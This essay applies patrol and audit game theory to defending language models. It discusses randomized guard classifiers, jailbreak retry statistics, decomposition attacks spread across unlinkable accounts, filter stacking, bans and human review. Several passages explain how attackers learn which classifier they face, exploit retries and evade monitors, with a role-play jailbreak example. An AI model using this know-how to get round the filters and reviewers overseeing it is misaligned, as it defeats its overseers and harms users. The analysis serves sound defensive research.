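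In simulated patrols with nine cells and nine time steps, the maximum-entropy lottery did almost as well as if nothing had leaked, even when the attacker could see six of the nine cells at the start. The standard lottery did worse as the attacker saw more. When a patrol can continue in many ways, its starting position becomes less useful for predicting where it will be later. Xu and colleagues also found that plans tailored to a suspected leak did worse than maximum entropy when the suspicion was wrong or the attacker had planted it.

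These are averages over random zero-sum games, where leaks can only hurt the defender. In January 2018, a version for air marshals was being tested before deployment.

### Watching a language model

A burglar can watch a building for a month before trying to break in, but someone who wants to jailbreak a language model usually learns about its defenses by sending it prompts. A prompt that tests whether a jailbreak works is itself a jailbreak attempt, and if it succeeds, the attacker already has what he wanted.

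An attacker testing a language model's defenses can do damage while still learning how they work. Suppose a service randomly selects a guard classifier for each message, and a particular jailbreak gets through 5 percent of the time. To estimate that rate to within one percentage point, the attacker would need about 1,800 attempts, and around 90 of them would succeed. In a patrol model, the attacker learns the probabilities before the game starts and does no damage while learning them.

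The attacker can also usually tell at once whether his message was blocked, because he gets either a stock refusal or a full answer. After a refusal, he may not know whether the model's training or a classifier stopped him, but he can change the wording and try again.

If the service keeps the same randomly chosen defense across requests, a reply can also reveal which defense the next request will face. Suppose the service has two classifiers and assigns one to each account at random. The first misses jailbreak X but catches jailbreak Y, and the second catches X but misses Y. The first also wrongly blocks a harmless question about cleaning products, which the second lets through. An attacker who has learned this on other accounts can ask about cleaning products, see which classifier he has, and send the jailbreak it misses. Asking that question first raises his chance of getting through from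 50 percent to 100 percent.

This is the curse of correlation, applied to successive messages instead of neighbouring cells. If the system draws one of two classifiers at the start and keeps it for ten messages, only two sequences of classifiers are possible, compared with 1,024 if it draws again for each message. Each message has the same coverage either way, but drawing again means that the reply about cleaning products reveals only which classifier handled that question, rather than the classifier for all ten messages.

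Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy. If a company runs such a model for its customers behind a published set of classifiers and probabilities, the attacker can study the whole mechanism on his own computer without leaving a trace on the company's systems, but he can't predict the company's next random draw. This is close to what the patrol model assumes. If the attacker only wants output from his own copy, randomization does not help the company, because he can choose the draw himself or remove the classifiers.

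### The order of moves

Police have to place a checkpoint before they know which road an attacker will take, whereas a guard classifier reads a message before deciding what to do about it. The classifier's developer still moves first in one sense, because its training and threshold are fixed before the message arrives. But those settings determine how the classifier responds to each message, while a patrol schedule can't respond to an attack the police haven't seen.

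Coverage therefore means something different in the two settings. A road is uncovered when no officers are there, whereas a classifier can run on every message and still miss a jailbreak it does not recognize. Randomizing whether a classifier runs makes sense only if running it every time costs too much. Switching randomly between classifiers can also make it harder for an attacker to rely on a known blind spot.

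Reading the message first also makes the random choice of classifier easier to hide. The Coast Guard has to send a boat out before an attack begins, and anyone on the quay can see which way it went. A language-model service can wait until the message arrives before choosing a classifier, so the attacker has to commit to his wording before there is any choice to discover.

This advantage disappears in a game where the attacker reacts to each reply. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu treat a conversation as a game with perfect information, in which both sides see every earlier move. The attacker opens with a prompt. The language model can accept it, reject it or redirect the conversation, and the attacker reads the reply before writing the next prompt. They call the model the leader because it commits to a reply that the attacker then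 answers, although that reply is itself a response to a prompt.

If the conversation ends in a jailbreak, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise both get 0. The solution works backwards from the end of the conversation, so that each reply takes into account the best prompt the attacker could send next. In one example, the attacker asks the model to play a character called ExplodoBot3000. The model declines and offers a safety tip, which looks safe but keeps the conversation open. The attacker then asks how the character might explain smoke, and if the model answers, the jailbreak succeeds one step later.

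The defender in Han and Zhu's game gains nothing by randomizing. Both sides see every move and one side's gain is the other's loss, so at each point some deterministic choice is at least as good as any random one. In patrol scheduling, the attacker chooses without seeing the random draw, but Han and Zhu's attacker always sees the latest reply before his next move.

The full game is too large to solve because nobody can list every possible prompt. Han and Zhu borrow a search method from robot motion planning. It grows a tree of prompts by generating a new prompt, finding the most similar one already in the tree and creating a prompt between the two. Accepted and redirected prompts grow new branches, and rejected ones become dead ends. The defense, called the Purple Agent, runs this search to find jailbreaks close to the current conversation and block them in advance. Han and Zhu call a conversation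 stable when the current prompt is safe and small variations on it almost never jailbreak the model. They call it fragile when the current prompt fails but many similar ones would work.

The attacker in this game uses the model's replies to guide its search, as people do when they probe a real service. The payoffs are less realistic. A safe answer and a block are both worth 0 to the defender, so a model that rejected every prompt would get a perfect score. A provider that used this game to choose its defenses would have to add a penalty for turning away harmless users.

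### Hidden rules and hidden feedback

Some defenses depend on the attacker not knowing the rule they follow. *AlcaTRAz* adds punctuation marks to each prompt to disrupt the exact wording on which many jailbreaks rely. An evolutionary search chose where to put them. On a scale where 10 means full compliance with a harmful request, the most common score fell from 10 to 2 across 33 models and 22 types of attack. Answers to harmless questions scored 8.35 out of 10, compared with 8.62 without the defense.

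The attacker in these tests did not know about the defense, which applies the same rule to every prompt, without randomness. An attacker who learns the rule can work out what the model will read and test new wordings against it. The paper compares the defense with SmoothLLM, an earlier one that randomly changes several copies of a prompt and combines the results. An attacker who knows how SmoothLLM works still can't predict which characters it will change. *AlcaTRAz* needs only one copy, so it takes less compute, but it lacks that unpredictability.

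Other defenses try to hide whether an attack has worked. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) studies *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in a document or web page that a model will read. His system first has the model rewrite outside material as plain factual statements, which removes most embedded commands. It then answers the user's question normally, without mentioning that it blocked anything. An attacker who sees the answer has to work out whether the instruction survived.

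The system also draws a new random string for each request and uses it to mark where each block of text begins and how much the block is trusted. An attacker writing a web page can't imitate a trusted block because he doesn't know the string. The string in Shkolnikov's example has eight characters, and if each can take 16 values, a single guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right. A patrol lottery has far fewer options, so an attacker's guess about where the guards are is often right. The string only prevents forgery, so the model can still obey an instruction in a block that is correctly marked as untrusted.

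Shkolnikov tested the system against adaptive attackers with different amounts of information, using 30 scenarios for each and a budget of ten attempts. One attacker knew the defense's design and had a replica of its rewriting step. Another saw only the answers. The system stopped each attacker in 87 percent of scenarios, compared with 94 percent for a fixed set of attacks. With so few scenarios, the true rate for either attacker could plausibly be from 70 to 95 percent, so the equal scores do not show that inside knowledge is useless.

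They also don't measure the benefit of hiding from the attacker whether an attempt worked. Shkolnikov gave the attacker who saw only answers a separate model that judged whether each attempt had worked. He argues, reasonably, that a real attacker without this judge could do no better, but only a test with and without the judge would show how much worse the attacker would do.

Hiding success from the attacker is also harder with jailbreaks than with prompt injection. Someone who plants instructions in a web page may never see the model's answer to another user, but someone attempting a jailbreak reads the reply and can see whether it contains the harmful text he wanted. A service could disguise some failures by giving a plausible but useless answer, which might fool an attacker who lacks the expertise to check it, but would also mislead any harmless user whom the classifier had wrongly flagged.

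### Which parts of the assumption transfer

A language-model provider has good reason to assume, as the airport police do, that attackers know the probabilities a randomized defense uses. Attackers can estimate them from replies, share what they learn and sometimes study a published copy. A defense that relies on keeping its rule secret may stop working as soon as someone works the rule out.

Hiding the draw works well for language models, as it does for patrols, if the service draws again after each message arrives. The attacker then has less chance of seeing the draw in advance than a poacher who watches rangers leave their camp. If the service keeps one draw for a whole account, the first few replies can reveal it. A fair test of either design would therefore give the attacker the classifiers, the probabilities and as many accounts as he could realistically open, and withhold only the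 random numbers not yet drawn.

In the patrol model, the attacker watches first and attacks later, but these stages aren't separate for a hosted service. An airport attacker watches the patrols, then makes one attempt without knowing the result of the random draw. Someone attacking a chatbot also doesn't know the draw when he sends each message, but he sees the response immediately and can send another.

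## How many attempts the attacker gets and what a failure costs

At the two-terminal airport, the best plan guards the richer terminal two thirds of the time, so an attack there succeeds with probability 1/3. If the police imprison everyone who fails, a lone attacker's chance of ever succeeding is also 1/3. A group with three people to send, one each night until somebody gets in, succeeds about 70 percent of the time, because all three fail with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27. An attacker who can walk away from each failure and try up to ten times succeeds 98 percent of the time.

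In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

To limit an attacker to a 1/3 chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on the richer terminal, the police would have to guard it on 96 percent of nights and leave the other terminal almost unguarded.

Retries also change which plan is best. Suppose the attacker gets two free attempts and stops once he succeeds, and the defender uses the same guarding probabilities on both nights. Under the two-thirds plan, the attacker's expected gain is 5.56. If the defender always guards the richer terminal and gives up the other, the attacker gets 5, and no other probabilities lower that figure. Against a single attempt, randomizing cut the defender's expected loss from 5 to 3.33, but one free retry eliminates that benefit. The benefit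 survives more retries when the targets are equally valuable. With two terminals worth 10 each, a defender who picks one at random each night loses an expected 7.5 over two attempts, compared with 10 for a defender who always guards the same one.

A penalty for failure can deter an attacker even when he can retry. If he loses F each time he is caught, one attempt at the richer terminal is worth 10/3 − 2F/3 to him, which falls to zero when F is 5. If he keeps trying until he succeeds, he fails twice on average, so he expects 10 − 2F, which is also zero when F is 5. A penalty that deters one attempt therefore deters any number of them. Better guarding reduces the penalty needed. If guards stopped 95 percent of attempts, the attacker would fail 19 times on average for each success, and a penalty of about 0.53 per failure would be enough.

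All of this assumes a fresh draw every night. A fixed draw, where the guard stays at whichever terminal the first lottery selected, fails in a different way:

| | Fresh draw each night | Fixed draw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering the richer terminal within ten attempts | 98% | 33% |
| Best chance of entering either terminal within two attempts | 89% | 100% |
| Attacker's expected gain from two attempts | 5.56 | 6.67 |

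If the guard's position is drawn once and then kept, an attacker who finds the guard at one terminal goes to the other. But if he cares only about the more valuable terminal and the guard is there, he gains nothing by coming back.

### When patrol games repeat

Most patrol theory avoids these problems by assuming a single attack. The 2010 result that a defender can often use the same plan whether or not the attacker is watching depends on this assumption. Many such properties fail when the attacker can strike several targets.

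For example, suppose one guard protects three targets and the attacker strikes two at once. Each cell gives the figure for a guarded target, then for an unguarded one.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss | 0, 5 | 0, 1 | 18, 20 |
| Attacker's gain | 9, 10 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |

The attacker always strikes target 1 and one other target. If he has seen the defender's plan, she can steer his other attack from target 3 to target 2 by guarding target 3 a third of the time, and she loses 2.67 on average. If he hasn't seen the plan, guarding target 3 can't change where he strikes. She then always guards target 1, because a guard there saves her 5 for certain and a guard at target 3 saves at most 2. He strikes targets 1 and 3, and she loses 20. She therefore needs to know whether he has seen the plan, even though her guard can cover any single target.

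In randomly generated games, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) found that the defender's best plan against an attacker who watches first usually stopped being an equilibrium plan against one who can't watch once the attacker could strike several targets. Simultaneous attacks also make the defender's best commitment harder to compute. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) proved in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* that this problem is NP-hard.

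Poachers who return every season can learn from their earlier failures, whereas simultaneous attackers have no chance to learn from one another's. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues recruited people online to play poachers in a park of 25 squares guarded by nine rangers. The players could see the probability that each square was guarded, but not where the rangers were. Each player placed one snare per round for five rounds, and an average of 38 people finished each version of the game. Between rounds, the researchers used the players' choices to update their model of the poachers, then computed a new patrol plan.

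Players who had succeeded chose a similar square in the next round 75 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent of those who had failed. Kar and colleagues built this into a model called SHARP. It scores each kind of square by

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

and averages the score over the rounds so far. A high score raises the model's estimate of how attractive similar squares will be. SHARP gives these scores little weight after the first round, when the players have reacted to only a few levels of coverage, and more weight later.

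Models without this feature did badly at first. On one map, the defender's average payoff in the second round was −5.26 with an earlier model, −0.10 with SHARP and −0.18 with a cautious plan that did not predict the players' behavior. The model PAWS was originally based on did worst on both maps where the researchers tried it. Repeated attacks give the defender data, but a model fitted too confidently to the first few attacks can be worse than having no model.

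A player caught in this game lost some bonus money and came back for the next round, so the penalty for failure was about as small as it is for someone attempting a jailbreak. But each round took about four days, and the defender could change the plan after every attempt, whereas a chatbot user can send hundreds of prompts before the provider changes anything.

### The Nag Factor

Machine-learning researchers found the same problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker alters a picture slightly so the program mislabels it, and some defenses add random noise to make this harder. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that the randomness helps an attacker who resubmits the same picture. They call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

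Suppose a randomized classifier labels a given picture correctly with probability p. If it draws new noise each time, the probability that it labels the picture correctly in all of N attempts is p^N, which shrinks as N grows unless p is 1. A deterministic version draws its noise once and reuses it, so it gives the picture the same label every time.

Suppose the randomized classifier is right 90 percent of the time on every picture, and the deterministic one is always right on 90 percent of pictures and always wrong on the rest. Both score 90 percent on a test with one attempt per picture. After ten attempts per picture, the randomized classifier has been right every time on only 35 percent of them, while the deterministic one has been right every time on 90 percent.

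Lucas and colleagues tested this on *randomized smoothing*, a defense that makes many noisy copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. To find the probability that the defense would mislabel a picture on a single attempt, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. They compared this randomized defense with a deterministic version that used the same noise every time. The randomized version was less robust to repeated attempts at every vote size, including the 100 copies that the defense's inventors had used. Larger votes reduced the problem because their results vary less.

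Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fixing the noise helps an attacker who can examine the defense and tailor the picture to it. Smoothing was about equally robust with random or fixed noise once the vote included five copies or more, and a second defense was nearly as robust one way as the other. A third, DiffPure, resisted 88 percent of attacks with random noise, 67 percent with fixed noise, and 83 percent when it alternated between two noise patterns. Lucas and colleagues emphasize that most of the protection survived without randomness, but DiffPure's 21-point drop is substantial. The two-terminal example would lead us to expect such a drop, since an attacker can plan around a fixed draw.

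The Nag Factor argument assumes that the attacker resubmits exactly the same input. People attempting jailbreaks can also change their wording. A deterministic guard classifier always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, but it may block one version of a request and miss another. If the attacker can't predict which versions it will miss, each rewording is a kind of new random draw, even though the defense isn't random.

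### Language models at one attempt and at many

Chatbots commonly produce their answers with some randomness, so the simplest test is to repeat a harmful request word for word. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 50 requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, using the default randomness setting of a popular program for running such models. Another language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. By its scores, none of the requests succeeded when each got one answer, and half succeeded when each got 100.

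If every request had the same chance of success, a 50 percent success rate after 100 attempts would mean about 0.7 percent per attempt. Testing each of the 50 requests once would then usually produce no successes.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent 100 harmful requests, without any jailbreak technique, to six models under several limits on the number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once.

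| Model | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 36 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 83 | 94 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56 | 63 | 67 |
| Llama 3 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 22.67 | 30 | 34.33 | 36.83 |

These models are all older than the ones the companies offered in late 2026, so the success rates may be out of date. How they grow with more attempts is more informative. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 5 percent after five attempts to 9 percent after 80. It would have risen to 56 percent if every request had the same chance of success. The model evidently refused most of these requests almost every time and was unreliable on a few, so extra attempts mainly helped the attacker with those few.

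The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N can therefore exaggerate what retries achieve when p is an average over requests. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) analyze the case where the probability varies between requests in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. Let P be the probability that the model answers a given request safely. All k answers to that request are safe with probability P^k, so the share of requests that have not succeeded after k attempts is the average of P^k over all requests.

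What matters in the long run is how many requests have a P very close to 1. Suppose P is 50 percent for every request. After ten attempts, only 0.1 percent of requests have not succeeded. If P is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average after one attempt is the same, but 9 percent of requests have not succeeded after ten attempts and 1 percent after a hundred. Halder and colleagues combine both cases in one approximate law for large k:

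share of requests not yet successful ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

Here C is a constant, and ν is smaller when more requests are close to the safest level. If the model is almost perfectly safe on some requests, μ is zero and the share falls slowly, as a power of k. If even the safest requests have a real chance of getting an unsafe answer, μ is positive and the share falls exponentially.

Research from 2024 had already found the slow pattern for requests without adversarial text. Halder and colleagues found that adding adversarial text could change the slow pattern to the fast one in weaker models, while a stronger model kept the slow one. Under attack, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave a safe answer at most about 90 percent of the time, even on its safest requests. At that rate, fewer than 1 percent of requests would get a safe answer on all of 50 attempts. The researchers tested models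 with up to 70 billion parameters and explained the two patterns with a theory from the physics of magnets. They claim only qualitative agreement with the measurements, so the fitted curves are a poor way to predict a particular model's failure rate far beyond the number of attempts tested.

By the same arithmetic, if a guard classifier stops 95 percent of attempts and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 14 attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once. Real attempts are less independent. A deterministic guard that reads only the prompt will keep blocking a prompt it has blocked once. If the guard reads the model's answer, repeating the prompt gives the attacker another chance whenever the model words its answer differently.

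### Do repeated attempts inflate the figures?

Some researchers think that counting an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works makes it look more effective than it is. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, say that a jailbreak prompt with a high published success rate may work only five times out of ten when repeated. They propose counting a prompt as successful only if an automated judge labels the result harmful ten times in a row. This rule lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points in the 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested.

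The drop came from randomness in the judge's verdicts. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed that randomness, the success rate was the same whether they required one harmful verdict or ten. When they made the judge as random as their tests allowed, one attack's rate under the ten-verdict rule fell from 86 to 32 percent. The test set also had only ten prompts, so a single changed result moves the rate by 10 points. Their measurements are a good reason to avoid noisy judges, but they don't show that successes after many attempts aren't real. An attacker who needs a dangerous answer only once can use a prompt that works half the time, since it takes two attempts on average.

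However, repeated attempts multiply a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 1 percent of safe answers as harmful, it will record at least one false success for 63 percent of requests after 100 safe answers each. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested 100 answers per request. An evaluator that only checks for refusal phrases counted every request as a success, twice the rate that the language-model evaluator gave. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

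Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting cumulative failures under repeated requests, because a model that refuses once can still behave unsafely when asked again. This seems right when a single answer is enough to cause harm. The failure rate after many attempts estimates what a persistent attacker can get, while the rate at one attempt estimates how much work it will take him.

### Bans, identity checks and vetted access

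A refusal does the sender almost no harm, so a provider that wants to penalize failed attempts has to act against the person or the account. OpenAI's account-level measures range from stricter refusals to police reports. The reports come closest to an arrest because they can affect the user outside the service.

The value of a ban depends on what a new account costs. Suppose a provider closes an account after three blocked jailbreaks, and 5 percent of attempts get through. An attacker with one account succeeds before the third block about 14 percent of the time. If he can open new accounts freely, he will need about seven on average to succeed once. At 20 dollars each, they would cost him 140 dollars, which would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group.

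A stricter rule would punish more innocent users. If the guard wrongly blocks one harmless message in a thousand, closing accounts after three blocks would each year shut out about 8 percent of innocent users who send a thousand messages a year. The airport police have less of this problem because they can search a car and let an innocent driver go.

Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. If each person can have only one account, the attacker in this example is back to 14 percent, unless he borrows or steals other people's identities. Vetted access goes further by offering a dangerous capability only to people the provider has approved in advance, such as security professionals. They could lose their jobs and reputations over a failed attempt, which would be far worse than paying for another account. Legal risk can also make failure worse for an attacker, but only if the provider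 can identify him and a court can reach him. Identity checks and vetted access both exclude people who have good reasons to use the service but can't or won't prove who they are.

Providers see accounts, but one attacker may control many of them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, study harmful tasks that no single request reveals. A monitor can stop these tasks if it knows which requests belong together, but an attacker can spread the requests across accounts that the provider cannot link.

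The first case is an attacker who makes one fixed attempt. A defense can be useful here if most harmless users who make similar requests have long-standing accounts, because the monitor can then screen new accounts more strictly. If many of these harmless users also have new accounts, the monitor can't distinguish them from the attacker and has to treat both alike.

If the provider limits the share of harmless requests it will block, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100 percent as he retries, even against the best possible monitor. For example, if his request looks exactly like a harmless one, a monitor that may block only 1 percent of such requests will let it through 99 percent of the time, and the chance that two attempts in a row are both blocked is only 1 in 10,000.

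Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. No policy stopped the attacks while wrongly blocking at most 1 percent of these harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. In one comparison, an attacker who never adapted succeeded 47.2 percent of the time, while one who learned only from which requests the monitor allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4 percent.

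The result applies when new accounts are free and can't be linked to each other. The paper lists three remedies: reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. A provider therefore can't solve the problem with a better classifier for individual requests. It has to spend money on identifying its users or require them to spend something to establish an identity.

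### The race to find and repair weaknesses

Like an attacker, a provider can keep searching its own system for weaknesses, and it can repair the ones it finds. Majumdar and Chavan ask when this is enough.

The analysis assumes a fixed list of N possible attacks. Each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given unrepaired attack, repairs always work, and later updates never undo them. Under these assumptions, the provider repairs the whole list in at most N/ε rounds on average. With 1,000 attacks and ε at 1 percent, it has at least a 95 percent chance of finishing within 991 rounds.

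The provider can repair all the attacks much sooner if each repair covers a whole family of similar ones. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each round tests one at random. Repairing them one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If they form 20 equal families and each repair covers one family, the average is about 72 rounds. But if longer conversations and new tools keep adding attacks, the provider may eventually repair each one and still always have some left to repair.

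For a system that behaves randomly, Majumdar and Chavan allow an attack to count as repaired once its chance of success is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1 percent, an attacker who retries a "repaired" attack could still have up to a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

The second half of the paper models a single weakness as a Stackelberg game. The defender first chooses a discovery rate m (how fast she finds weaknesses before anyone exploits them) and a repair rate μ (how fast she fixes them afterwards). The attacker observes both and chooses how much effort a to spend searching. Each unit of effort adds r to his own discovery rate and costs him c_A. He gains v for each unit of time that he can exploit the weakness.

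He finds the weakness before she does with probability ra/(ra + m), and he can then use it for an average time of 1/μ. His expected payoff is

(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − c_A · a

The first small amount of effort brings him vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c_A per unit. Each further unit brings less than the one before, so if the first is not worth its cost, none is. He therefore stays away when

m · μ ≥ vr/c_A

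The defender can meet this condition by finding weaknesses faster, repairing them faster, or both. Halving the attacker's search cost doubles the product she needs from these two rates. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, v = 4 and r = 1, and shows what happens if she leaves both rates at 1 when the search cost falls.

| Search cost c_A | Product needed to deter | Chance of compromise with both rates at 1 |
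|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 75% |

A program that writes and sends prompts automatically would lower c_A. Bans and identity checks would raise it, because the attacker would have to spend more on accounts for the same amount of searching. If these measures doubled c_A, the defender could deter the attacker with half the product. The model has no separate penalty for failure, so it can't represent an attacker who fears prison more than expense.

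Cheaper attacks also make deterrence a worse investment. For a defender whose existing rates do not already deter attack, and who can only buy faster discovery, paying for full deterrence makes sense only if the cost of one extra unit of discovery rate is at most

L · c_A / (2vr)

where L is her loss per unit of time while the weakness is being exploited. When c_A falls by half, she needs twice the product, but the most she should pay per unit to reach it also falls by half. Beyond some point, she does better to accept that some attacks will succeed and limit how long they last.

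In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, with c_A at 0.25, a defender who can invest only in discovery chooses a discovery rate of 2.78, while one who can also invest in repair chooses a discovery rate of 1.21 and a repair rate of 2.30. The attacker succeeds 58 percent of the time against both, but repair reduces the expected time under compromise from 0.58 to 0.25. The values are not calibrated to real attacks, so the percentages mean little for any actual service. Still, the example suggests that when a provider can't make failure expensive for attackers, repairing jailbreaks quickly after they succeed can be a better use of money than trying to find every one first.

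## Scarce guards, known targets and predictable attackers

Police randomize patrols because they have too few officers to guard every target at once. A language model provider that can pay for the computing can run a guard classifier on every message, so the main reason to randomize doesn't apply.

### Two filters

Suppose a provider has two filters, A and B. For each message, it can toss a fair coin to choose which one to run, or it can run both and block the message if either flags it.

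| Jailbreak | One filter at random | Both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Both recognize it | Stop it every time | Stop it every time |
| Only A recognizes it | Stop it half the time | Stop it every time |
| Only B recognizes it | Stop it half the time | Stop it every time |
| Neither recognizes it | Never stop it | Never stop it |

Running both filters is at least as good in every row, whatever the odds of the coin. A guard at the front door can't also watch the back door, but filters A and B can both read the same message.

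The comparison also holds against an attacker who learns from each block and succeeds as soon as one message gets through. The two filters together would block any message that the randomly chosen filter blocks. Whatever his plan, he would therefore send the same messages to either system until the random one let something through, so he never needs more messages to beat the random system than to beat both filters together. The argument does not strictly cover an attacker who also sends harmless test questions, because he may learn different things from the two systems.

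Luo and Han found that a filter with 86 million parameters reduced the success of five kinds of attack by 54.0 percent on average, and one with 7 billion parameters reduced it by 79.9 percent. Using both filters together reduced it by 86.7 percent. A provider that instead picked one of the two at random for each harmful request, and kept it through all the retries, could expect the average of their separate reductions, about 67 percent.

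With both filters in place, 13 percent of the original successes remained, a little more than the 9 percent or so expected if the filters' misses had been independent. The attacks were selected because they worked well on undefended models, and Luo and Han acknowledge that this selection may leave out attacks aimed at particular defenses.

### The price of running both

Running two filters also blocks more harmless messages than running one. Suppose each filter stops 80 percent of jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless messages, and their errors are independent. Running both stops 96 percent of jailbreaks but blocks about 2 percent of harmless messages. Running one chosen at random stops 80 percent of jailbreaks and blocks 1 percent of harmless messages.

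A provider that can't accept a false alarm rate above 1 percent can still run both filters if it makes each more lenient, so that each wrongly blocks only 0.5 percent. The pair then beats the random choice unless halving a filter's false alarms lowers its detection rate by more than about 25 percentage points, to below about 55 percent of jailbreaks.

Luo and Han's three recommended combinations show how delay, memory use and false refusals can grow:

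| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Added delay | Total parameters | Harmless test questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters | 86.7% | None | 7.1 billion | 1.2% |
| Two input and two output filters | 94.6% | 0.48 s | 35.1 billion | 8.0% |
| Two input filters, a rewritten prompt and three output filters | 97.4% | 2.16 s | 43.1 billion | 7.6% |

The reductions come from tests on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The refusals come from GPT-5.4-mini, which refused none of the 250 questions without these defenses. The questions were written to sound dangerous, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Adding the small filter to the large one, as in the first row, has very little downside. It did not measurably lower the quality of ordinary answers, which was already 9.6 percent worse with the large filter alone.

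These drawbacks give a provider reasons to limit the number of filters, but they rarely justify choosing at random among cheap filters it could run together. Randomizing makes more sense when a check is too expensive to run on every message.

### Where checks are scarce

Human reviewers are the clearest example of scarce guards. If a service handles ten million conversations a day and its filters flag one in a thousand, reviewers have 10,000 conversations to check each day. Fifty reviewers who each read 100 a day can check half of them. If they always start with the conversations the filters score highest, an attacker who learns this can aim for a score just below the lowest one they reach.

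A slow, compute-intensive model that reads whole conversations creates the same problem. The provider may use a lightweight filter to choose which conversations it reads, but then a jailbreak that the filter misses never reaches the slower model. Sending that model a random sample of the unflagged conversations at least partly closes this gap.

Repeated attempts can help the defender. Suppose the provider samples 5 percent of unflagged conversations for an expensive check that detects 90 percent of the jailbreaks in the sample. A single jailbreak has a 4.5 percent chance of being caught, but an attacker who uses 50 of them in separate conversations has a 90 percent chance of being caught at least once. This can deter him only if the provider can impose a penalty he cares about.

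*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) provides the closest game-theoretic model. Its main example is a hospital whose employees can open patients' records. The hospital can't investigate every access, so it commits to a probability of auditing each one, and the employee chooses a violation knowing those probabilities. The model extends an ordinary security game by adding a punishment x, which the hospital also chooses in advance and which an employee suffers only if an audit catches him.

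Write p for the probability of an audit. With the same payoff symbols as in the patrol game, the two sides expect

employee: p · (Aᶜ − x) + (1 − p) · Aᵘ

hospital: p · Dᶜ + (1 − p) · Dᵘ − ax

The last term is the harm that severe punishment does to the hospital. The hospital suffers it whether or not it catches anyone, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace. A language-model provider that readily suspends accounts would suffer similar harm when cautious customers leave.

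The two-terminal example shows what punishment adds. Suppose an attacker can make one of two harmful requests, worth 10 and 5 to him, and a reviewer has time to check only one kind. If the reviewer catches him before he receives the answer, he gains nothing and suffers x. With a probability p of checking the first kind, he has no reason to make either request if

px ≥ 10(1 − p) and (1 − p)x ≥ 5p

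Multiplying the two conditions gives x² ≥ 50, so x must be at least 7.07. The reviewer then checks the first kind 59 percent of the time and the second 41 percent. Without punishment, the provider loses 3.33 under its best plan. With full deterrence, it loses 7.07a, where a is its loss per unit of severity, so full deterrence is worthwhile if a is less than about 0.47.

If the review happens the next day, the attacker keeps the answer even when the reviewer catches him. The conditions become px ≥ 10 and (1 − p)x ≥ 5, which require a punishment of at least 15. Slow review therefore requires a punishment about twice as severe, and a provider that can't identify the person behind an account may be unable to impose it.

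Choosing the punishment also makes the game harder to solve. For a fixed punishment x, a linear program finds the best audit plan, as in the patrol game. When x can vary, the constraints multiply x by the audit probabilities, and the defender's payoff may rise and fall several times as x increases. Blocki and colleagues show that at the optimum, apart from some special cases, every target other than the one attacked either gets no audits or is exactly as attractive to the attacker as the attacked one. This reduces the problem to finding the roots of polynomials, which can be done in time polynomial in the number of targets.

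The 2013 model has one auditor who can check any target. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends it to several auditors who can each check only some targets, and lets punishment vary by target. This suits a provider whose biology reviewers can't judge computer code. But reviewers also make mistakes, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) still lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem for its audit policies.

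### Targets that nobody can list

The Los Angeles airport has eight terminals, and security experts could estimate how much harm an attack on each would do. A language model has too many possible prompts to list or value individually, so a provider would have to group them into a manageable number of targets to use a patrol model.

For a language model, the obvious candidates for targets are harm categories such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Like terminals, they are few and differ in value, and experts can at least rank them. But a filter's coverage of a category depends on the attacker's wording, unlike a guard's coverage of a terminal. A filter that stops 95 percent of test prompts about fraud offers almost no protection against someone who knows a wording it misses.

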